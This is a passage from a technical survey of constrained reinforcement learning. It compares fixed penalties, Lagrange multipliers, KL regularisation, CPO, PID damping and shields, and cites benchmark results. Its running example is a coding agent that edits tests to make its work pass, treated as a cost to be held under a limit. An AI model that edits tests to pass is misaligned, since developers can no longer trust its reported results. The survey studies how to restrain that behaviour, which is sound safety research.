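Suppose the coding agent trains on 1,000 equally common bugs and can decide separately for each whether to edit the tests. Editing raises its chance of passing by a different amount for each bug. Under a penalty of weight w, the best policy edits the tests wherever that gain is greater than w. Any weight between the tenth- and eleventh-largest gains therefore gives an edit rate of 1%, and the resulting policy is also the best one under a 1% limit. If the gain were the same for every bug, the edit rate would jump from 100% to zero as the weight passed that gain. A fixed weight therefore works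 better when the incentive to misbehave varies from task to task, although the range of suitable weights may be narrow and the developer doesn't know the gains beforehand.

#### Why one reward cannot contain a limit

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) trace the difficulty to the axioms of expected-utility theory. The independence axiom requires that if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Bowling and colleagues give a four-outcome example in which a constrained objective violates this axiom.

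The same reversal can occur with the coding agent. Policy A never edits the tests and passes 60% of the time, while B edits them in 2% of episodes and passes 62% of the time. If the agent may edit the tests in at most 1% of episodes, A is better because B is infeasible. The developer could instead flip a fair coin before each episode, using A or B on heads and a third policy, C, on tails. C never edits the tests and passes 58% of the time. The mixture of A and C passes 59% of the time. The mixture of B and C passes 60% of the time and edits the tests in 1% of episodes, so it is feasible and better. An expected total reward can't produce this reversal, because averaging A's and B's scores with C's doesn't change which is higher.

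*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a larger class of goals that includes constrained problems. These goals cannot, in general, be reduced to a fixed reward for each state and action, but the paper recasts them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. Changing a multiplier during training corresponds to the second player's choice of reward.

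### When the trade-off curve sags

The zero-gap theorem relies on the freedom to mix policies. Without that freedom, the trade-off curve can sag, and a fixed weight then fails more badly than it does with a tie. Ramirez and colleagues show this with their sine and cosine example, in which the task is to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

Since cos x falls as x grows, the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. For ε = 0.6, that is x = 0.644, where cos x = 0.8. A penalty of weight c changes the objective to cos x + c sin x, which is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at one end. If c is less than 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. If c is greater than 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but has the worst value of the original objective, cos x. If c equals 1, both ends are minima.

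Using the optimal multiplier as the penalty weight does not help either. For ε = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.75, and at that weight the penalised objective is 1 at the left end of the arch, 0.75 at the right end and 1.25 at the constrained solution. The constrained solution, which the developer wants, has the highest penalised objective on the arch, so an optimiser that minimises this objective moves away from it.

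The duality gap here is not zero, because the best bound from any weight is 0.4, at c = 1, and the constrained optimum is 0.8. If the problem allowed random choices, picking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise would satisfy the limit on average and give an average objective of 0.4, which closes the gap. CMDPs permit this kind of mixing, unlike the cosine problem, so the example has little bearing on reinforcement learning over all possible policies. It is more relevant to a neural network, whose parameters can't always represent a mixture of two policies.

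*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) makes the general point that a sweep over fixed weights finds only trade-offs on the convex hull, the shape a string makes when pulled tight around all the achievable points. The paper adds that an ordinary multiplier method has the same limitation, because it also maximises a weighted sum at each update. This is true of plain multiplier updates, but damped updates do reach the constrained solution of the cosine problem.

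### How a KL penalty changes the answer

With the KL penalty that is common in language-model training, the constrained problem is to

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d,

where π_ref is the starting model, or reference model, and β > 0 sets the strength of the pull towards it. For a fixed weight λ on the cost, the best policy has an exact formula:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β).

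The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response y by a factor that grows with the response's net reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains why only one policy is optimal. The KL term makes the objective strictly concave in the response probabilities, so two different policies can't both maximize it.

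This removes the obstacle in the two-state and monitoring problems. The constrained solution always maximises the weighted objective at λ*, so if only one policy does, that policy is the constrained solution. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses this argument for language-model training, where one response counts as one action. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version for problems with many steps, which covers an agent that runs commands and edits files. Both papers assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack.

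In the two-state problem, a little regularisation is enough for a fixed penalty to reproduce the constrained solution. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 towards a reference that moves right half the time, the odds of moving right are exp((1 − w)/0.1). A weight of w = 1.11 makes these odds one to three, so the agent stays 75% of the time, as the constraint requires. Without the KL penalty, the same weight would make the agent always stay.

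The fixed weight recovers the solution of the regularised problem. A developer who wanted the highest reward within the limit, regardless of distance from the reference model, gets a somewhat different policy from the one they wanted. A multiplier method that trains with the same KL penalty also targets the regularised solution.

#### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. The good answer has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The bad answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. With β = 1, the model gives the bad answer with probability

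e^(1 − λ) / (1 + e^(1 − λ)).

Without a penalty this is 73%. For a limit of 10%, the odds must be one to nine, so 1 − λ = ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2 and λ ≈ 3.2. A developer who fixes the weight at 3.2 and finds the best policy gets exactly the constrained solution.

Now suppose the reward for the bad answer rises to 3, perhaps because the developer has switched to a grader that overrates it even more.

| Weight on the cost | Bad answers, reward 1 | Bad answers, reward 3 |
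|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 3.2 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% |
| 5.2 | 1.5% | 10% |

The weight of 3.2, which was exactly right before, now allows bad answers 45% of the time. The new constrained solution needs a weight of about 5.2. A multiplier would rise towards that value during training in response to the higher rate of bad answers, while a fixed weight would stay at 3.2 until someone checked it.

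The same thing can happen without a new grader. Suppose a bad answer earns a reward of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. A single penalty weight of about 4.57 then keeps the average rate of bad answers at 10%, with 2.7% in the first group and 17.2% in the second. If the second group grows to 80% of the prompts, the average rises to 14.3%, although neither the model nor the weight has changed.

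How precisely a developer must set the weight depends on β. With β = 1, setting the weight 0.1 too low raises the rate of bad answers from 10% to about 11%. With β = 0.01, the correct weight is about 1.02, and setting it 0.1 too low raises the rate to almost 100%. As β shrinks, the smooth response approaches the sudden jump of the two-state problem. The theorem still holds for every positive β, but it is less useful in practice when the pull towards the reference is weak.

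### Finding the weight before training

The exact formula could be used to find λ* without trial runs. Since the best policy for each λ is known, D depends only on λ. It is convex, and its slope is the limit d minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ. If λ* is positive, the slope there is zero, so the expected cost equals d.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) turns this into a two-stage method. It first minimises the constrained problem's dual function to find the optimal weight, then trains the model once on the reward with that weight fixed. The second stage is an ordinary fixed penalty, so this is the strongest practical case that a penalty can reproduce a constrained solution. However, the first stage needs the constraint threshold as an input, so the developer still sets a limit and doesn't have to guess the penalty weight.

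*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same one-dimensional search without training the model. Instead, it tilts the reference model's responses towards high net reward when the model answers a prompt.

To carry out the search, a developer needs to know how the cost changes with the weight. They can estimate this by sampling responses from the reference model and reweighting them by the exponential factor. This works well in the two-answer example, where half the samples are bad. But if the reference agent edits tests in only 0.1% of its attempts, a sample of 1,000 contains about one edit, and the estimate for every weight depends on that single attempt. Latham and Moharrami assume that they can compute the exact policy and its averages over prompts. They say this can be practical for a finite list of candidate responses but is a substantial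 assumption for unrestricted text. Their guarantee covers only the average over a fixed distribution of prompts.

Correcting an initial guess at the weight can also take little compute. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its experiment began with a model trained at a fixed weight of 2, which exceeded the constraint's threshold. An adaptive multiplier then rose, and fell once the model was within the limit. This adaptive phase took 20 training steps with a batch size of 16, or less than an hour. The weight of 2 was therefore a poor choice for that threshold but a useful starting point.

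Depending on the training algorithm, the weight's effect can also differ from what the formula predicts. Girgis and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with fixed penalties for stepping in lava, using weights from 0 to 1. When they combined reward and penalty before GRPO standardised them, even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. In the two-answer example, a weight of 0.01 would lower the rate of bad answers by only about 0.2 percentage points.

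The likely reason is the normalisation effect that also appeared with multipliers. If all 16 attempts at a task earn the same reward and one steps in lava, the penalty is the only difference within the group. Standardising then gives that attempt the same large negative score whether the weight is 0.01 or 1. A developer who used λ* from the exact formula in this setup could end up far below the limit, because the algorithm would not be maximising the objective that the formula solves.

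### From policies to networks

In an unregularised CMDP, no fixed penalty weight singles out the constrained policy if that policy lies partway along a straight edge of the trade-off curve. Adding a KL penalty removes this obstacle, at least for the regularised problem, so a suitable fixed weight does single out the constrained policy. The remaining disagreement is about how a developer finds that weight, and who notices when a change in the reward or the mix of tasks means a different weight is needed.

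The exact results all assume that training can set a policy's probabilities freely, but a developer adjusts the parameters of a network. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the KL-regularised objective is no longer concave in those parameters, so practical methods alternate between approximate policy updates and multiplier updates.

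Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the loss from using a network shrinks with ε. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1, where the largest possible difference is 2. That may be loose for a 1% limit, and the bound covers only what the network can represent, not what gradient descent will find.

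Incomplete training affects the two approaches differently. Suppose the model in the two-answer example trains with the correct fixed weight of 3.2, but training stops when the log-odds of the bad answer have moved only halfway from the reference to the optimum. The model then gives the bad answer 25% of the time, which is 15 percentage points over the limit. A multiplier would keep rising, possibly well past 3.2, because the measured rate is still over the limit. The weight that brings an imperfectly trained network within its limit may therefore differ from the theorem's λ*.

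## What the guarantees promise and what they assume

Theorems about constrained training differ in whether they limit how often the final policy misbehaves or the average rate over training. If a coding agent edits the tests in every episode during the first half of training and never does so again, its final policy meets a 1% limit, but its average over training is 50%. Another agent could average within the limit over training and still end with a policy that always edits the tests. The theorems also differ in what a developer must know beforehand.

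| What the guarantee covers | Method | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Average over training | Multiplier | Slack, unbiased cost estimates, a best policy for each multiplier |
| Final policy | Multiplier with regularisation, optimistic steps or a tighter threshold | A unique optimum, damped updates or known slack |
| Every update | Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | An exact update and a very small trust region |
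| Every episode | Shield with a backup policy | Accurate estimates of future risk |
| Every action | Filter that substitutes the nearest safe action | A model of the environment and a set of safe actions |

### The average over training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a theorem for multiplier methods about averages over the agent's whole history. They divide time into epochs, and in each epoch the agent follows the best policy for the current multiplier λ. They assume that some policy meets every limit with slack, that the cost of a step never differs from the limit by more than B, and that the measured cost is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true cost. If the process runs forever, the average cost is then within the limit with probability 1, and the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best reward achievable within the limits, where η is the multiplier's step size.

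The argument is short for one constraint. Let x_k be the cost minus the limit in epoch k, and let λ start at zero. Each update adds ηx_k to λ, and clipping at zero can only raise the result, so after K epochs

(x₁ + … + x_K)/K ≤ λ/(ηK).

The average violation therefore goes to zero as K grows, because the slack assumption prevents λ from growing in proportion to K. In the earlier multiplier example, edit rates of 3.69%, 3.0% and 1.5% raised λ to 1.038 with η = 20. The average excess was 1.73 percentage points, which equals 1.038/(20 × 3). If λ is no higher than 5 after 1,000 updates, the average excess is at most 0.025 percentage points.

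For the reward, compare the policy in epoch k with the best feasible policy π*. The first has the higher weighted score, so J_R(π_k) ≥ J_R(π*) + λ_k x_k. Squaring the multiplier update gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k x_k + η²x_k².

Adding this up over all epochs shows that the average of λ_k x_k is at least −ηB²/2, which limits the loss of reward.

The reward guarantee can be too weak to rule anything out at practical step sizes. For the coding agent, B is 0.99, because an edit counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01. With η = 20, the guarantee permits a loss of 9.8, but the pass rate can't fall by more than 1. A step size of 0.01 reduces the permitted loss to half a percentage point, but λ would then need more than 7,000 updates to reach 2 at an edit rate of 3.69%. The worst case is pessimistic, however. If the measured rate always stays within 4 percentage points of the limit, the same argument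 gives a loss of at most 1.6 points at η = 20.

#### Why the last policy may fail

The theorem does not justify stopping training and deploying the current policy. In the monitoring problem from the previous section, that policy may never leave region 1.

One remedy is to keep updating the multiplier λ after deployment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do this with a policy trained to take λ as an input. They tested it on a larger monitoring task, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. A coding agent deployed this way would need a monitor that counts its edits while it works.

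The other remedy is to store the policies from training and pick one at random for each episode. Averaging their weights does not work, and neither does averaging their action probabilities, as the two-step example in the previous section showed. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 stored policies take up 14 terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each new multiplier, whereas ordinary primal-dual training takes a gradient step. In the simple monitoring problem, the gradient-trained policy took about 8,000 rollouts to change after the multiplier crossed the critical value. The average was still correct, but the temporary violation was larger.

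#### When the last policy converges

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the policies approach the constrained solution if only one policy maximises the weighted reward at the optimal multiplier. A KL penalty of strength β makes that policy unique.

The two-answer example from the previous section shows how fast the last policy can converge. At its solution the model gives the bad answer 10% of the time, and raising λ slightly lowers that probability by 0.1 × 0.9/β = 0.09/β per unit. Near the solution, each update therefore multiplies the error in λ by

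1 − 0.09η/β,

assuming that the model finds the best policy for each λ. The error shrinks only if η is less than about 22β. With β = 1, a step size of 20 works. With β = 0.01, the step size must be below about 0.22.

Without a unique optimum, the policy and the multiplier can cycle indefinitely. In the simplest case, where the weighted score is the product of the policy's error and the multiplier's error, simultaneous gradient steps of size η multiply the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Optimistic methods replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which estimates the next gradient and makes the path spiral inwards. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* applies these methods to language models.

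Unlike the theorem about averages, these results justify deploying a single late checkpoint. They still allow large violations earlier in training, and a policy that approaches the limit from above may be slightly over it whenever training stops.

### How far one CPO update can overshoot

CPO's guarantee applies to each update separately. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an exact update meets the limit according to its own estimate, the new policy's true cost satisfies

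J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest KL divergence that the trust region allows, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one.

The overshoot has the same source as the error in Zhang and colleagues' hinge method, which also estimates costs in the situations the old policy visited. The difference between the situations the old and new policies visit builds up over the episode, which contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and adding up the costs over the episode contributes the other.

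At common settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. Suppose the limit is a discounted cost of 1, which corresponds to violations in 1% of steps, and ε is 0.1. To guarantee that the cost stays below 2 after an update, δ must be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 20,000 times smaller than the usual setting. The size of each update shrinks with the square root of δ, so training would need about 140 times as many updates to change the policy by the same amount.

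Practical code also departs from the exact update that the proof assumes:

- It uses a linear approximation of the reward and the cost, and a quadratic one of the KL divergence.
- It runs a limited number of conjugate-gradient steps instead of inverting the matrix H exactly.
- It estimates the future effect of each action with a learned value network.
- It estimates the current cost from a batch of episodes and checks the proposed step on the same batch.

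Sampling error alone can be large compared with a 1% limit. If the true edit rate is 1%, the rate measured in a batch of 500 episodes has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The bound also doesn't apply to CPO's recovery steps.

### Training against a tighter threshold

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) guarantees that the resulting policy meets its limit d by training against a stricter threshold, d − κ. The margin κ is larger than the error the algorithm may leave, so a policy that ends slightly over the stricter threshold still meets the original limit.

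The margin reduces reward only slightly if there is enough slack. Let ζ be the slack of the safest policy. A developer could use that policy in a fraction κ/ζ of episodes and the best feasible policy in the rest. This mixture meets the tighter threshold and loses only κ/ζ of the difference in reward between the two policies. In the earlier coding agent example, the safest policy has a pass rate of 60%, and no other policy exceeds 65%. A margin of 0.2 percentage points is a fifth of the slack, so it lowers the pass rate by at most 1 point. The margin can shrink as training data grow, but halving it takes four times as many samples.

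"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost, averaged over the randomness of training, is within the limit. An individual training run may still return a policy that exceeds the limit, and the guarantee does not cover the policies used during training. The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, a known amount of slack, and a simulator that can start from any state and action. It shows that a suitable constant for setting κ exists but does not give its value, and Bai and colleagues set it to 0.02 in their experiment, which controlled a queue with six possible lengths. Averaged over 200 runs, training with the margin satisfied the constraints and earned a similar reward to training without it.

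#### What strict feasibility costs

Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, compare the data needed for approximate and strict compliance. Their algorithm estimates the environment from simulator samples and then solves the estimated problem. In both cases the reward may fall short of the optimum by ε, and under approximate compliance the costs may also exceed their limits by ε. With m constraints, S states and A actions, the sufficient numbers of samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, are

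approximate: m·S·A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: m³·S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

With one constraint, the strict bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². If violations are limited to 1% of steps and γ = 0.99, a policy that never violates has a discounted slack of ζ = 1, which makes the factor 10,000. The strict version needs more data because its estimates have to be more precise than its safety margin, which is proportional to (1 − γ)ζε.

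Unlike Bai and colleagues' result, this guarantee applies to an individual training run, with a probability the developer chooses. But the developer must know a lower bound on the slack, which Buckley and colleagues concede is hard to estimate in practice. The algorithm also returns a mixture of all the policies from training.

These formulas give no usable sample size for a language model, because each possible text is a separate state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

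A margin is still useful when a developer tests the finished model. Suppose the developer releases a coding agent only if it edits the tests in at most 4 of 1,000 new episodes. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the 1% limit meets this condition about 3% of the time, so meeting it is good evidence of compliance. Training that aims precisely at the limit will therefore usually produce an agent that can't be released, whereas an agent with a true rate of 0.2% meets the condition about 95% of the time.

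### Rare episodes with very high costs

The results so far all limit an average cost. A limit of 25 on the average cost per episode allows an agent to incur no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,500 in the other. In general, if costs are never negative and average d, at most one episode in k can have a cost of k times d or more. The example reaches this maximum for k = 100.

The gap between the average and the tail also appears in Moghimi and Ávila Pires's driving agents. Each agent had a limit on either its average cost or its average excess over a budget of 25. Some agents trained on many budgets and others on only this one.

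| Limit applies to | Training budgets | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost when over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess | Many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | One | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess | One | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

With many budgets, limiting the excess cut the average excess from about 7.6 to 0.6 and reduced the return by only 2%. If the average excess is 0.6, the cost can reach 50 in at most 2.4% of episodes, whereas an average cost of 25 would allow that in up to half of them. With one budget, the limit almost eliminated the excess but reduced the return by 18%.

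Limiting the excess to zero removes the slack that the multiplier theorem requires, because no policy can have a negative excess. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance, and they name the lack of theoretical guarantees as a key limitation of their method.

#### A separate limit for each example

An excess limit still averages over tasks, so an agent could overspend mainly on one kind of task. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead gives every training example its own limit and multiplier. They tested this in supervised fine-tuning of small language models.

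In a task that ranked text passages, the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples was 105 with a fixed penalty, 120 with an average limit and 2.4 with a separate limit for each example. In a safety task, the figures were 0.32, 0.31 and 0.09. Neither a stricter average limit nor a larger penalty removed the largest violations in passage ranking. A single weight applies equally to every example, including those that already comply, while a separate multiplier rises only for an example that remains over its limit.

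In the safety task, separate limits led the model to refuse every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit lowered the win rate by 9%. Hounie and colleagues measured these results on new examples but leave a theoretical guarantee for such examples to future work.

Reinforcement learning makes separate limits harder to enforce. In the safety task, the limits apply to the model's probability of giving a fixed refusal, which a developer can compute exactly. But a developer can only estimate how often the model edits tests on a particular bug by sampling repeated attempts. If the true rate is 1%, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no edit, so each multiplier would respond mostly to chance.

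### Checking actions before they take effect

A filter can prevent violations at every step, even while the policy is still poor. It compares the agent's proposed action u with the set of safe actions in the current state, and executes the closest safe action:

minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² over all safe actions ũ.

If the proposed action u is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. The safe set is difficult to define because an action can be harmless now but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it accelerates when it is 41 metres from a wall, it does not crash immediately, but a crash soon becomes inevitable. The safe set must therefore contain only actions after which the agent can remain safe indefinitely. To construct it, a developer needs to know how actions change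 the state and how large any disturbances can be. The agent must also start in a state where a safe action exists.

#### The filter in the environment or in the policy

Filtering can make learning harder. If the largest safe acceleration is 3, proposals of 5 and 8 both become 3 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines how this loss of information depends on whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or built into the policy and differentiated through.

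Both placements have the same best achievable return. They also produce identical updates for algorithms that sample actions from a distribution and learn only the value of each state. The proof covers basic policy-gradient methods but excludes PPO.

The two placements differ for deterministic algorithms, whose policy chooses one definite action. When the filter is inside the policy, the gradient is exactly zero in the direction that the filter removes. When the filter is in the environment, the agent learns a value for each proposed action. A perfect estimate of that value would also have zero gradient in that direction, but in practice estimation errors leave some. In tests of a deterministic algorithm on four control tasks, placing the filter in the environment did clearly better on three and about equally well on the fourth.

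Markgraf and colleagues then penalised the distance between the proposed and executed actions. The penalty only helps the agent learn, since the filter already ensures safety. Placing the filter in the policy, with the better of two such corrections, matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method. For agents that sample their actions, the penalty helped on three tasks and slightly lowered performance on the navigation task.

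#### Shields with a risk budget

Some environments are too random for any action to be perfectly safe, but a shield can still limit the probability that an episode contains a violation. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent has a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that minimises risk. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup from then on. If that probability exceeds the step's risk allowance, the backup acts instead. With a total allowance of 1% over 100 steps, each step could receive 0.01%.

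Goodall and Belardinelli state that the shielded agent stays within the total allowance if the backup alone would do so from the start. However, the backup's risk can add to the risk allowed for task actions. Suppose the backup's first action carries a 0.9% risk and the backup is perfectly safe afterwards. The shield may block the task policy at the first step, so that the agent incurs the 0.9%, and then allow 99 task actions with a risk of 0.009% each, for a total of about 1.8%. A developer can correct for this by reserving part of the allowance for the backup.

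The remaining requirements depend on what the developer knows about the environment. If the transition probabilities are known, the shield works from the first step of training. If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state on the order of (H/p)²S times, where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent, p is the tolerated error and S is the number of states. With H = 10 and p = 0.0001, the agent must try each action in each state on the order of 10¹⁰S times, including the actions that the shield is meant to block. If the agent estimates risk without modelling the environment, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training.

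### Penalties and two-sided projection by comparison

A fixed penalty gives training one unchanging objective, so the earlier bound on overspending a budget extends to imperfect training. If the coding agent trains with a penalty of weight w and its penalised score ends g below the best possible, its edit rate is at most

(0.05 + g)/w.

Here 0.05 is again the difference between the highest pass rate and the pass rate of the agent that never edits. With w = 5, a shortfall of 0.02 raises the bound from 1% to 1.4%. For a hinge penalty of weight ρ, the excess over the limit is at most g/(ρ − λ*). If λ* is 5 and ρ is 10, the same shortfall again gives a bound of 1.4%, and raising ρ to 25 lowers it to 1.1%. The multiplier theorem gives no such bound for the last policy. In practice the developer does not know g for a neural network, and a larger weight may increase it.

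Two-sided projection does not guarantee feasibility, because it only holds the cost near its starting value. Shorter steps reduce the drift from curvature, since the error in each step is proportional to the square of its length. In the earlier example, where 1,000 steps raised the edit rate by 2 percentage points, 2,000 steps of half the length would raise it by about 1 point. A consistent error in the cost direction b is harder to remove. It increases editing in proportion to step length, so shorter steps over the same distance add up to the same total.

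## How constraint violation behaves during training

Suppose the coding agent edits the tests in 5% of its episodes under a limit of 1%, and the multiplier λ starts at zero with a step size of η = 10. Each update adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 to λ. If λ must be 2 to cancel the reward for editing, it reaches that value after five updates, and the agent is over its limit until then.

The multiplier is also slow to fall once the agent is back within the limit. Suppose each update changes the edit rate by 2 − w percentage points, where w is the weight on the cost, and the rate always stays between 0 and 5%. When λ reaches 2, the rate is still 5%, so λ keeps growing. The rate drops below 1% after ten updates, and by then λ is 3.28. An agent that never edits the tests is only one percentage point below the limit, so λ falls by at most 0.1 per update. (Without the 5% cap, a violation could raise it by up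 to 9.9.) λ takes 14 updates to fall below 2 again, and for 13 of them the agent edits no tests at all, even where a repair requires it. The rate then rises above the limit again and keeps swinging between about 0 and 2%, with each cycle taking about 20 updates.

### Damping the multiplier

Without damping, the multiplier and the cost behave like a mass on a spring. Let x be the excess J_C − d, and let k be the amount by which an extra unit of weight lowers the cost in one update. Then λ grows at a rate of ηx, and x changes at a rate of −k(λ − λ*). Together these give

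x″ = −kηx,

which is the equation of a spring without friction. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The multiplier is already the integral term, since it adds up past violation. The proportional term responds to the present violation, so the weight on the cost becomes

w = max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).

Above zero, the equation for x is now x″ = −kKx′ − kηx, and the new term, −kKx′, acts as friction. The oscillation disappears if K is at least 2√(η/k), which is about 63 in the example. The table uses K = 50, which is close enough to remove most of the oscillation.

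| After update | Weight, λ only | Edit rate | Weight, with K = 50 | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 5.0% | 2.46 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 3.28 | 0.3% | 2.12 | 1.3% |
| 15 | 2.81 | 0% | 2.02 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.31 | 0% | 2.00 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 1.74 | 1.7% | 2.00 | 1.0% |

The proportional term supplies a weight of 2 at the first update and falls to almost nothing by the time the rate reaches the limit. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise the weight while the cost is still rising towards the limit. It is also the most sensitive to noise. At a true edit rate of 1%, the difference between two batches of 500 episodes has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, so implementations usually smooth this term and keep it small.

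Proportional control is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian, an older method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (K/2)(J_C − d)².

Its gradient is g − (λ + K(J_C − d))b, which is the same update. CSPO's correction is a version of this that acts only when J_C exceeds the limit d.

Damping can't remove all of the violation. If λ starts at zero and has to end at 2, the excess summed over the updates must be at least 2/10 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The damped version accumulates about 20 points and then stops. The undamped version accumulates 33 before it first gets under the limit, and the slack that follows does not undo that violation. To get the total below 20 points, the developer has to use a larger η or start λ above zero, for example at its final value in an earlier run.

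A fixed penalty applies its full weight from the first update. In this example, a weight of 3 would reduce the rate from 5% to 1% in four updates and to zero in the fifth, and it would then stay at zero. Two-sided projection would hold the rate at 5%.

### Final costs on robot tasks

The largest recent comparison comes from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. The agents navigate around hazards, walk under a speed limit, or keep certain feet off the ground. Each episode has a cost limit of 25. The comparison covers unconstrained PPO and seven safe-RL methods, including PPO with a fixed penalty. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, usually with ten random seeds.

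In the table, a method is safe on a task if its final policy has an average cost below 25, and it wins if it has the highest reward among the safe methods. Wins are out of 24 combinations of task and level. The last column gives the largest amount by which the method's final cost exceeded the limit on any combination.

| Method | Safe, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall | Wins | Largest excess |
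|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 2 | 1,220 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 1 | 393 |
| Multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 | 0.3 |
| PID control | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Budget penalty (Sauté) | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% | 1 | 456 |
| Hinge penalty (P3O) | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 8 | 4.0 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 6 | 7.5 |
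| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% | 3 | 11.3 |

FOCOPS solves nearly the same trust-region problem as CPO but uses a first-order update that needs less computation. No method was best on both safety and reward. The hinge penalty did best most often, but its weight here is not fixed and rises while the policy is over the limit.

The safe percentages don't show how far each method was from the limit. PID control exceeded the cost limit of 25 five times, but never by more than 1.5, and a method that aims for exactly 25 will often end up slightly above it. The plain multiplier passed more often partly because it was more cautious. On the second level of the Point Goal navigation task, it had a cost of 7.3 and a reward of 16.7, while FOCOPS had a cost of 24.6 and a reward of 73.3.

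The fixed penalty failed differently. It exceeded the limit 12 times, by between 8.8 and 393. The same weight of 1 gave a cost of 151 when the agent had to push a block past hazards, and a cost of 1 when a humanoid had to walk under a speed limit. The humanoid left nearly all of its budget unused and earned less reward than the agent with a multiplier. These results show that one weight does not transfer between tasks. Tomilin and colleagues did not tune the weight for each task, so a tuned weight might still work.

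CRAX also provides some evidence on whether multipliers tolerate a wide range of step sizes in reinforcement learning, a question left open earlier. On two of three tasks, the final cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 when the step size increased tenfold. On the third, the largest step size gave a cost of 28.3. These tests used three seeds.

Reward was much more sensitive, mostly to ordinary PPO settings. Reducing how much each PPO update could change the policy raised the block-pushing reward from between 25 and 34 to about 81 for the multiplier, PID control and the hinge penalty. All three then overtook FOCOPS, so the count of wins depends as much on the shared settings as on the methods.

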